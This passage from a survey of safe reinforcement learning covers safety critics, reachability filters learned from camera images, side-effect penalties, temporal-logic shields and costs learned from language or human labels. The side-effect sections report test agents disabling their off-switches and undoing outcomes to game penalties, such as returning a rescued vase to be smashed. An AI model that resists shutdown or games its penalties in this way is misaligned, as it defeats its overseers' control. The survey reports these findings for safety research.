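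Another test had two drones pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. They had to avoid the walls, stay more than 0.5 m apart and, if possible, remain within 0.8 m of each other so they could communicate. The drones trained with RESPO, which gave priority to avoiding the walls, never touched them, while those trained with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods did. However, making the learning rate of RESPO's network for $\phi$ much higher or lower produced policies that earned little reward. RESPO also does not prevent violations during training.

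### Critics trained only on catastrophes

RESPO still receives a cost for every violation. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only a signal that a catastrophe has happened, such as a robot falling over, so nobody has to rate how dangerous the earlier states were. The signal ends the run, so the total cost of a run is either 0 or 1, and limiting its expected value limits the probability of catastrophe.

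A network called a safety critic learns to predict the probability of a catastrophe for each state and action. Because its early training data contain few catastrophes, the critic is deliberately trained to overestimate the risk. Training fits the critic to the observed outcomes, but also raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks the predicted risk. If the risk is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and takes the least risky action if none passes.

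Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing an upright block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced catastrophes during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and performed the tasks as well or better. Some catastrophes occurred even when the permitted probability of one was set to zero. The critic has to learn from failures, so this approach does not suit a robot whose first failure could kill someone.

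A critic of this kind also differs from $V$ in that it estimates the risk under the current policy, while $V$ describes the best the system could do. If a reckless driver never brakes, the critic will rate being 200 m from the lorry as deadly, although stopping from there is easy. The critic's estimates have to change as the driver improves.

Teaching a network which actions are safe is also hard, because an action that has not yet led to a catastrophe may still do so later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) avoids the need for safe examples by training a classifier to tell whether an action came from a run that ended in an unsafe state or was drawn at random from all runs. If the classifier's output is $F$, the probability that the action leads to an unsafe state is $F/(1-F)$, so an output of 0.2 means a risk of 25%. During training, the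 method subtracts this risk from the reward at each step and ends a run once the risk passes a threshold. In four robot simulations, it outperformed other methods that had no model of the environment.

### Learning the failure set from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must not spill an open bag of sweets. No sensor measures where each sweet is, and it would be extremely difficult to write a formula for the motion of a soft bag. Their method learns both the failure set and the dynamics from camera recordings.

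1. Record images and actions from many runs, including failures, and train a world model on them. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts how each action will change it.
2. Label the images as failed or not failed, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures. This takes the place of the margin function.
3. Start from recorded images, let the world model imagine what would follow from various actions, and train $V(z)$ and a safety policy on these imagined runs with the discounted update.
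4. In operation, predict the next latent state for each proposed action and apply the switching rule.

A person only has to recognise a spill once it has happened. The value function works out which earlier movements made it inevitable.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where they could compute the right answer. They gave the method images and the car's heading, and compared it with a version that had the exact state. The image-based policy stayed safe from 240 of the 250 starting points where avoidance was possible, and the exact-state policy from 246.

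They then had a simulated arm lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The comparison below covers 50 runs per method. The risk critic used the same world model and failure classifier, but estimated a discounted probability of failure, as CMDP-based methods do.

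| Filter | Lifted safely | A red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter had only one fewer failure in 50 runs than the stricter risk critic. Its main advantage was that, unlike the critic, it didn't stop the arm from doing its task. A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for any system that could hurt someone.

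For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs on a real robot arm. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 an operator lifted the bag without spilling it, and in 150 an operator spilled it. The researchers labelled the images by hand. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end from demonstrations with a sealed bag. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 64%. Sweets still spilled in about a quarter of the 15 runs with the filter, but all except one of these runs lost less than 5% of the sweets, whereas the policy alone often lost about 85%. A well-trained policy performed equally well with and without the filter.

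This filter works for one failure set at a time. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user choose the failure set after training by supplying an example image of what to avoid. Its filter treats a state as a failure if its latent state is similar enough to that of the example. Someone still has to calibrate the similarity threshold, which sets the size of the failure set, much as a minimum distance does in a hand-written cost.

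### When the model or the labels are wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its dynamics model. If the model assumes a dry road, the filter will let the car travel at 20 m/s until it is 25 m from the lorry. On a wet road, the car would then hit the lorry at about 12 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) starts with a conservative safe set and updates it as the robot gathers evidence about its dynamics. In the car example, the filter would use wet-road dynamics until the car's braking showed that the road was dry.

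Gaps in the data can make a learned model too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model for the simulated car on runs that contained no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Gaps can also be dangerous, because a model trained without examples of a bag spilling has no data from which to predict a spill. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses such failures, but its world model still learns from recordings with labels for the visible hazards.

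*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter during operation. At each step, the method compares the latent state the model predicted with the one computed from the camera image. Recent errors determine a range of plausible states, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value in that range, so it becomes more cautious when the model has been predicting badly. This helps if errors build up gradually, as they might on a road that is slowly getting wetter, but not if the model is accurate until it suddenly makes a dangerous error.

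Adjustments of this kind cannot restore information that the model has discarded. Suppose a world model's latent states are identical for an empty cup and a full one, because the two differ by only a few pixels. Tilting the empty cup is safe and tilting the full one causes a spill, but the filter has to give the same answer for both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that calibrating such a filter to rarely accept a failure makes it refuse the safe action as well. Designers can reduce the problem by adding safety labels to the world model's training, or by training a separate encoder on those labels alone. Both remedies require labels that cover the relevant distinction.

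Mistakes in the failure set itself are harder to notice. If the people who label the warehouse robot's images overlook crouching packers, caution about the dynamics will not correct the omission.

### Staying able to return

Some methods are meant to protect things that nobody listed, for example by requiring that a robot can always go back. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a constraint of this kind in a 2012 paper on safe exploration. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes it as preserving the agent's ability to reach its starting state, so the agent avoids an action that would make returning too unlikely. A robot that follows this rule won't drive into a pit or break a vase, because it could not undo either.

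*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related value. The designer names a base set, which for the warehouse robot might be its charging dock. The value of a state is the discounted probability of reaching the base from it without an unsafe step, so a state with a quick route back scores higher than one that requires a long detour. This keeps the robot able to return to its base, but it protects the vase only if the designer lists breaking it as unsafe. Requiring that the robot can return to the original state protects the vase without that list.

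Krakovna and colleagues identify two faults in the requirement to return to the starting state. First, it ignores how much damage the agent does. Once one vase has broken, the agent cannot return to the starting state, so breaking 99 more makes no difference to whether it meets the requirement. Second, it can lead the agent to prevent changes that it did not cause. If a customer is about to eat a meal, the agent can preserve the starting state only by taking the food away.

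### Relative reachability

To measure the size of the damage, Krakovna and colleagues look at all states and not just the starting one. Let $R(x; y)$ be how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$, from 0 if it cannot to 1 if it is already there. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big).$$

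This is the average loss of reachability over all $|S|$ states. Training subtracts it from the reward after multiplying it by a weight $\beta$.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken. If we ignore the robot's position and the time it needs, the robot can reach all eight possible states while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one state, for a penalty of 0.875. Each further vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before, so in a room with a hundred vases, the eleventh would add less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

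The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small gridworlds. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since that would have counted as a change. For the same reason, the general penalty in SafeLife rewarded agents for destroying growing patterns. Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt rescued it, collected the reward and then put it back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

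The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both kinds of behaviour. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalised once for a change and gains nothing by undoing it later. In another test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. Agents with a penalty based only on whether they could return to the baseline state took that route under all three baselines. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a longer route that left the box where it could still be moved.

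### Attainable utility preservation

Being able to reach a state is a crude measure of what matters about it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure instead how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \ldots, R_N$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return the agent could achieve on $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

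$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the agent could earn 5 on one auxiliary goal and 3 on another if it did nothing. If an action leaves the first at 5 and reduces the second to 1, the fraction is $2/8 = 0.25$.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so a random collection of goals is likely to include some that are affected, even if the designer never considered vases. Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, usually with 30 random reward functions, although as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The basic version completed four of the five tasks without the side effect but failed in the fifth, where the agent could disable its off-switch. The switch took effect only after a delay, so comparing the effects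 of a single step with those of doing nothing made disabling it look like a small change. A version that used a model to look nine steps ahead could account for the delay.

The formula penalises increases in ability as well as decreases because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off. Such an agent can achieve more on every auxiliary goal than one that accepts shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests of the never-acted baseline, agents with a loss-only penalty disabled the off-switch, while those with a penalty for any change did not. The drawback is that the formula also penalises beneficial changes.

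*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) went beyond small gridworlds and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still presents the same penalty as a way of encouraging reversible behaviour when the designer's reward may be wrong.

### Necessary damage and reversible harm

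Krakovna and colleagues point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible. A strict rule against irreversible acts would therefore forbid it. A penalty for such acts allows it if the reward is large enough, but this brings back the problem of choosing a weight. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than guessing, but it assumes that useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour as the weight falls.

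Doing nothing is not always a harmless baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent stopped acting at any moment. Because the baseline is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but then the designer has to define a sensible default for each task.

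The opposite objection, that a reversibility penalty misses unsafe behaviour that can be undone, is more serious for the warehouse. Passing ten centimetres from a packer leaves every state as reachable as before, so the penalty does not limit the close steps that concerned the company. Blocking the emergency exit is also reversible, because the robot can drive away. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for staying there is zero, because the robot would also stand still if it did nothing.

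## Specifying rules in logic and in plain language

A reversibility penalty lets a robot pass close to people, but the designer can forbid this with a rule, and the rule can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule might forbid a kitchen robot that has picked up a hot pan from passing near a person until it has put the pan down.

Suppose the robot's state includes its own position, the positions of people and whether it is holding a pan, but not whether the pan came off a lit burner. Carrying a hot pan past a cook is then represented by the same state and action as carrying a cold one, so any cost $c(s,a)$ must be the same for both. If the cost is 0, the robot may burn someone, and if it is 1, the robot also learns not to carry cold pans past anyone.

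### The rule in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes sequences of events. It starts from propositions, which are true or false at each step. The hot-pan rule needs three: *pick* (the robot lifts a hot pan), *near* (a person is within a metre) and *down* (the robot puts the pan down). Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with operators for time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use four:

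- $\mathbf{X}\varphi$ ("next") means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before then.
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step.

A first attempt at the rule is

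$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{pick} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{near}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{down})\big).$$

At every step, if the robot picks up a hot pan, nobody may be near until it puts the pan down. This is slightly wrong, because "until" requires the second event to happen. A robot that stood in an empty kitchen holding the pan forever would break the formula without endangering anyone. The "weak until" operator $\mathbf{W}$ drops this requirement. It allows $\psi$ never to happen, provided that $\varphi$ then holds forever:

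$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{pick} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{near}\;\mathbf{W}\;\textit{down})\big).$$

This version is a safety formula, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later ones. The first version is not a safety formula, because a finite recording cannot prove that the robot will never put the pan down.

Writing the formula also shows that the English sentence doesn't specify whether the robot may lift the pan when someone is already within a metre. Under the current formula, doing so breaks the rule. Putting $\mathbf{X}$ in front of the bracket after the arrow would give that person one step to move away.

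### From the formula to a cost

Every safety formula has a matching automaton, a simple machine that reads the run step by step and detects a violation as soon as it happens. A known procedure constructs it from the formula. The automaton for the hot-pan rule has three states:

| Current state | Event at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No hot pan picked up | Free |
| Free | Hot pan picked up, nobody near | Carrying |
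| Free | Hot pan picked up, someone near | Violated |
| Carrying | Pan put down | Free |
| Carrying | Pan still in hand, nobody near | Carrying |
| Carrying | Pan still in hand, someone near | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

The last row follows the definition of a safety automaton in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), under which an unsafe state never leads back to a safe one.

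The automaton turns the rule back into an ordinary cost as follows.

1. Start each run with the automaton in the state "free".
2. At every step, let detectors report which propositions are true, and move the automaton accordingly.
3. Give the policy the pair $(s_t, q_t)$ as its state, where $q_t$ is the automaton's state.
4. Assign a cost of 1 when the automaton enters "violated", and 0 at all other steps.

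The robot with the cold pan is now in state $(s, \text{free})$ and the one with the hot pan in $(s, \text{carrying})$, so the two can have different costs. PPO-Lagrangian needs no modification to train on these pairs. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows the robot to break the rule in up to 1% of runs. A designer who wants to count repeated close passes can leave out the "violated" state and assign a cost of 1 to every step on which someone is near while the automaton is in "carrying".

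This answers part of the objection that costs have no memory. A rule about sounding a horn before a corner works the same way. But the automaton's memory is limited to a finite number of states, and combining rules multiplies that number. Ten rules with three states each can produce $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combined states. A limit on the expected cost also averages over runs, as before.

An LTL formula is either true or false for each run. Subramani and colleagues use LTL to rank policies by their probability of satisfying the formula, which does not distinguish a robot that came within 90 cm of a cook from one that touched the cook with the pan. A reward machine, an automaton that selects a reward function at each transition, can make that distinction. Subramani and colleagues prove that LTL and reward machines can each express objectives that the other cannot.

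### Scoring how well a run keeps the rule

Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and time limits, and it can score how far a run is from breaking a rule. Suppose a pan stays dangerous for two minutes after it leaves the stove, and let $d$ be the distance in metres to the nearest person. The rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{pick} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,120]}\,(d \ge 1)\big),$$

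where the subscript gives the time limit in seconds.

The score, called robustness, follows the structure of the formula. The condition $d \ge 1$ scores $d - 1$. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period and "eventually" the highest. For a run in which the robot picks up one hot pan at time $t_0$, this gives

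$$\rho = \min_{t_0 \le t \le t_0+120} (d_t - 1).$$

A run scores 0.3 if the robot comes no closer than 1.3 m, and −0.3 if it comes as close as 0.7 m. A positive score means the run kept the rule, and a negative score means it broke the rule. Unlike an indicator cost, the robustness score falls as the robot approaches the limit, so it can guide training before the first violation. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) cites work that combines signal temporal logic with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and with control barrier functions.

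Like the safety value in reachability analysis, robustness depends only on the worst moment. It also compares quantities with different units. Suppose the rule requires the robot to stay a metre away or keep the pan below 50°C. If the robot is half a metre away and the pan is at 50.4°C, the two conditions score −0.5 and −0.4. "Or" takes the higher score, so the run gets −0.4 and looks almost acceptable because the pan is only a fraction of a degree too hot. The designer can rescale the quantities, but must then decide how many degrees should count as much as a metre.

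### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield blocks actions that could lead to violations, rather than discouraging violations with a cost. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield in four steps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

1. Translate the rule into an automaton.
2. Write a coarse model of everything that could happen after each action. The model may include events that never occur, but it must not omit any that can.
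3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act. Compute the states from which the agent can always keep the rule, whatever the environment does.
4. During training and operation, block every action that could lead out of these states.

The result is a safety filter, like those based on reachability, but the rule it enforces can refer to the past.

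Suppose people walk at up to 1.5 m/s and the robot needs 2 seconds to put the hot pan on the counter beside it. Anyone closer than 4 m could come within a metre before the pan is down, so the shield must make the robot start putting it down before anyone gets that close. It must also block the robot from picking up the pan when someone is already within 4 m. As with reachability, assuming the worst case for how people move can make the shield too cautious to be useful on an open floor.

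Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve must also hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second while none flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it is allowed to close again. The shield therefore keeps the valve closed above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules and the model of the tank, so nobody had to specify it.

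In their tests, a shield either gave the agent a list of permitted actions or replaced a forbidden action after the agent chose it. When the shield replaces actions, the policy may never learn to avoid forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Shields when chance plays a part

If every action carries some risk, a shield that blocks any action that could lead to a violation may leave the agent with no actions to take. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes shields that allow an action if its risk is below a threshold. The risk is the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

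However, limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run to the same level. An agent that takes a 1% risk of breaking the rule at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of breaking it during the run. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives a smaller example, in which two choices are each acceptable alone but together raise the probability of failure to 36%, above the limit of 30%.

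Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this with a violation budget that the shield carries through the run. Suppose the robot is allowed a 0.05 probability of breaking the rule and takes an action with a 0.02 probability of breaking it. If the action doesn't break the rule, the remaining budget is at most $(0.05 - 0.02)/0.98 \approx 0.031$. The violation budget resembles the remaining cost budget that Sootla and colleagues add to the state, but it limits a probability rather than a cost.

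Their shield also works when the designer has only samples of how the environment behaves. If a robot has carried a pan 100 times without dropping it, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of dropping it runs from 0 to about 3.6%. The shield plans for the worst probabilities in such intervals.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this in simulated environments, including a gridworld and versions of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the required probability of safety, while shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell short with small or moderate samples. But their shields earned less reward when data were scarce, and in a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to construct one.

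### A shielding experiment

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) tested a shield that learns to look ahead. In their larger environment, an agent crosses a simulated city of 43 by 43 cells. In half of the runs it is school time, and pedestrians stand on the shortest route to the goal. A military zone is always off limits. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and entering a forbidden cell ends the run.

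A short logic program contains the rule that an action is unsafe if it takes the agent into a cell with a pedestrian or into the military zone. The rule doesn't use temporal logic and covers only the next step. The program uses it to calculate the probability that each action is safe. An ordinary one-step shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For instance, if the policy chooses left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, and these are safe with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the shielded policy chooses left with probability 0.14.

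The new method applies the same adjustment to whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive north to the next junction". It trains a critic to estimate the probability that every step of option $o$ will be safe:

$$P(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(s,a)\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(s',o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the probability that the current step is safe, $s'$ is the next state, and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends there. A manoeuvre of ten steps, each safe with probability 0.95, is safe with probability of about 0.60. The critic learns from observed steps, so nobody has to write a model of the city.

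Ascari and colleagues repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer violations during training than an unshielded agent with the same manoeuvres, and 83% fewer than an agent trained with a Lagrangian method. Violations were close to zero when the critic was trained beforehand, but that training requires data from earlier runs. The agent with the one-step shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal.

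On a smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3 at each step, so it could hit a pedestrian even after choosing to stop. One-step shielding is weak here because the agent may not take the action that the shield checks. The new method had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when its critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained beforehand.

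These results all assume correct rules and error-free sensors. Pranger and Könighofer give further reasons why shields remain rare in practice. Their tool, which enforces rules written in a probabilistic temporal logic, needs a model of the environment in a specialised language and a program that translates the agent's observations into the model's terms. The tool can generate the model automatically for their gridworlds, but users must write it for other environments. The method also still handles only small state spaces.

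### Rules in plain language

Most people who could tell a kitchen robot about the hot pan cannot write an LTL formula. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow rules that crowd workers had written in English, 984 for a gridworld and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some rules limited the number of visits to a hazard, some set a minimum distance from it, and others depended on earlier events, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

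A network called the constraint interpreter takes the rule and the agent's view of the grid as input. It outputs a mask that marks the forbidden cells and a violation limit, which is the number of violations the rule allows. For rules about earlier events, the network also has a memory of what the agent has visited, which serves the same purpose as the automaton. The policy receives the mask and the violation limit along with its observation.

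In the tests, the agent had to pursue a new reward while following rules it had not seen before, and the environment gave it no cost signal. Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations than existing approaches. But they trained the interpreter on the correct masks and budgets, which came from the true cost. The workers also wrote their sentences from a hazard and a limit they had been given, so every sentence in the benchmark describes a cost that someone had already defined.

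*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the mask with a comparison between the rule and the whole trajectory so far. One network turns the rule's text into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the trajectory. Training makes the two lists similar if the trajectory breaks the rule and dissimilar otherwise. When the similarity passes a threshold, the system assigns a cost of 1. Another component assigns smaller costs to earlier steps that led towards the violation, such as stepping on lava when the rule forbids touching grass afterwards.

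The table shows the percentage of runs that broke a rule. "True cost" comes from programs the researchers wrote by hand to check for violations, and "text cost" comes from the trained networks. FOCOPS is another constrained training algorithm.

| Task | Algorithm | True cost | Text cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% |
| Gridworld | PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 40% | 28% |
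| Gridworld | FOCOPS | 58% | 48% |
| Robot navigation | PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% |
| Robot navigation | PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 35% | 11% |
| Robot navigation | FOCOPS | 41% | 10% |

Plain PPO, which ignores the rules, broke them in 88% of gridworld runs and 32% of navigation runs. The learned cost works better than the true one because the true cost stays at zero until a violation ends the run, which gives the agent little guidance. Without the smaller costs for earlier steps, PPO-Lagrangian with the text cost broke the rules in 56% of gridworld runs and 35% of navigation runs. The advantage therefore comes mainly from a denser signal, as with AutoCost, rather than from a more accurate interpretation of the rules.

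Dong and colleagues also measured how well the networks recognise violations. The networks caught 98% of violations, but 19% of their alarms were false. Together with the reported accuracy of 98%, these figures imply that about 8% of the test pairs were violations and that the networks raised false alarms on about 2% of the rest. If these error rates stayed the same as training made the policy safer, false alarms would account for a growing share of the remaining cost. Once violations fell to 1% of runs, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

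### Pretrained models as readers of rules

Dong and colleagues generated their system's training descriptions from templates, so the system still depended on a program that could recognise each kind of violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) instead uses language models already trained on large amounts of text. The agent infers costs from free-form rules and needs no true cost in training or evaluation.

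*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act by producing text. It maps a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" to a cost function and then solves the usual constrained problem. The designer no longer writes the cost formula but still must choose a budget.

For a robot, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could compare the camera's view with the written rule. A single image may not show where the hot pan came from, so the model would need video or a record of earlier events. It would also have to be fast enough to judge millions of training steps, or else label a sample of runs to teach a smaller network the cost.

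### Where each kind of rule can fail

The hot-pan formula depends on accurate detectors. If the detector for *near* misses a cook in one frame, it may catch the cook in the next. But if the detector for *pick* misses the moment when the robot lifts the pan, the automaton stays in "free" for the whole journey, and the robot can pass any number of people without a recorded violation. After a missed *down*, the robot keeps avoiding people even though it no longer holds the pan. Designers can reduce such errors by detecting a lasting condition, such as a hot object in the gripper, instead of a single event. Detecting a hot object requires a heat sensor or a reliable way to infer the temperature.

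A language model doesn't need a separate detector for each word, and it may handle cases that a one-metre threshold gets wrong, such as a cook behind a glass partition. But its interpretation is harder to inspect. It might stop applying the rule once the robot puts the pan on a trolley and pushes it past someone. Some of the crowd workers' sentences are ambiguous even to people. For example, "Do not touch the water or water will become risky" could forbid the first step into the water or only the second.

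A designer can test both approaches by writing short runs around the doubtful cases, asking several people whether each run breaks the rule, and comparing their answers with those of the automaton and the model. The designer can trace the automaton's mistakes to a particular detector or part of the formula and correct it. To test the model further, the designer can reword the rule without changing its meaning and check whether the model's answers stay the same. A third approach is to have a language model translate the plain-language rule into LTL, so that a person can check the formula before training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on translating language into LTL for robots.

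A rule in plain language may cover dangers that its designer did not foresee. The warehouse robot would block the emergency exit under any set of formulas that did not mention exits. A model told "do not put anyone at risk" might recognise the danger from what it had learned about fires and buildings. The designer could not assume that it would, though, and a test set written by someone who had never thought of the exit would not include that case.

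## Learning a cost from judgments of behaviour

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour that they could not have defined in advance. A packer who finds the warehouse robot parked in front of the emergency exit will object, even if nobody wrote a rule about exits. Several methods therefore collect people's judgments of what the agent has done and train a network to turn them into a cost for each step, which PPO-Lagrangian can use like any other cost.

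### Kinds of judgment

Labelling every step gives the most detail and shows exactly where the danger was, but a run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 labels. Giving one label to a segment or a whole run takes far less work but doesn't show which step caused the problem. People can also judge which of two runs was safer without having a threshold in mind, though the safer run may still be dangerous. Alternatively, a supervisor can watch the agent live and stop it or take over.

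Labels also need a convention for what counts as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues have a reviewer watch a whole run, then label each segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe step. They chose yes-or-no labels because people give less consistent answers when asked for numbers. Low and Kumar call a run unsafe only if its total cost exceeds the budget. A shift with three close steps and a budget of 5 is therefore unsafe under the first convention but safe under the second, so a designer who mixes the two will give the learner contradictory labels.

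Suppose a shift lasts 500 steps and the robot blocks the exit for 20 of them. The reviewer marks the shift as unsafe, and that label also covers the 480 harmless steps. Working out which steps made the shift unsafe is the credit-assignment problem. Solving it from such labels requires comparing many shifts, because harmless steps also appear in safe shifts and harmful ones do not.

### From segment labels to step costs

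Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, or RLSF. A network estimates $p_t$, the probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = \prod_t p_t.$$

The obvious way to train the network, making the observed labels as likely as possible, fails on long segments. If the network starts with $p_t = 0.9$ at every step, it predicts that a 500-step segment has a probability of about $10^{-23}$ of being safe. An "unsafe" label then agrees almost perfectly with the prediction, whichever steps were at fault, so the network learns next to nothing from it. When Chirra and colleagues tried this, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

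RLSF makes a crude substitution. For an unsafe segment, it replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that every step is:

$$1 - \prod_t p_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \prod_t (1 - p_t).$$

In effect, every step gets a copy of its segment's label. Training the network becomes an ordinary classification problem in which some labels are wrong. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits how large the original can be.

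With enough data, the estimate for a state and action approaches the fraction of its appearances that are in safe segments. Suppose a harmless spot near the packing tables appears 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones. Its estimate is $30/80 = 0.375$. RLSF assigns a cost of 1 to anything with an estimate below 0.5, so it marks the spot as unsafe.

If the labels are correct, an unsafe step cannot be mistaken for a safe one, because it never appears in a segment labelled safe and so its estimate is 0. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. The proof assumes feedback on every state and reviewers who never miss a violation. If reviewers overlook a crouching packer in 60 of 100 otherwise harmless segments, the close pass gets an estimate of 0.6 and a learned cost of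 0.

The number of harmless states the method marks as unsafe depends on how long the segments are and how badly the policy behaves. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, more than half of 69-step segments contain an unsafe step. Harmless states that are equally common in every segment then fall below 0.5, and the method marks them as unsafe.

Such mistakes also tend to last, because once the policy avoids a place that the cost wrongly marks as unsafe, it collects no more labels there to correct the error. It keeps visiting places wrongly marked as safe, so it continues to collect labels there. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this is partly why discarding older labels made their policies too cautious. They also tried raising the budget to compensate for the bias. This improved performance on one task, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the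 bias, and the size of the bias is unknown.

### Where RLSF needed step labels

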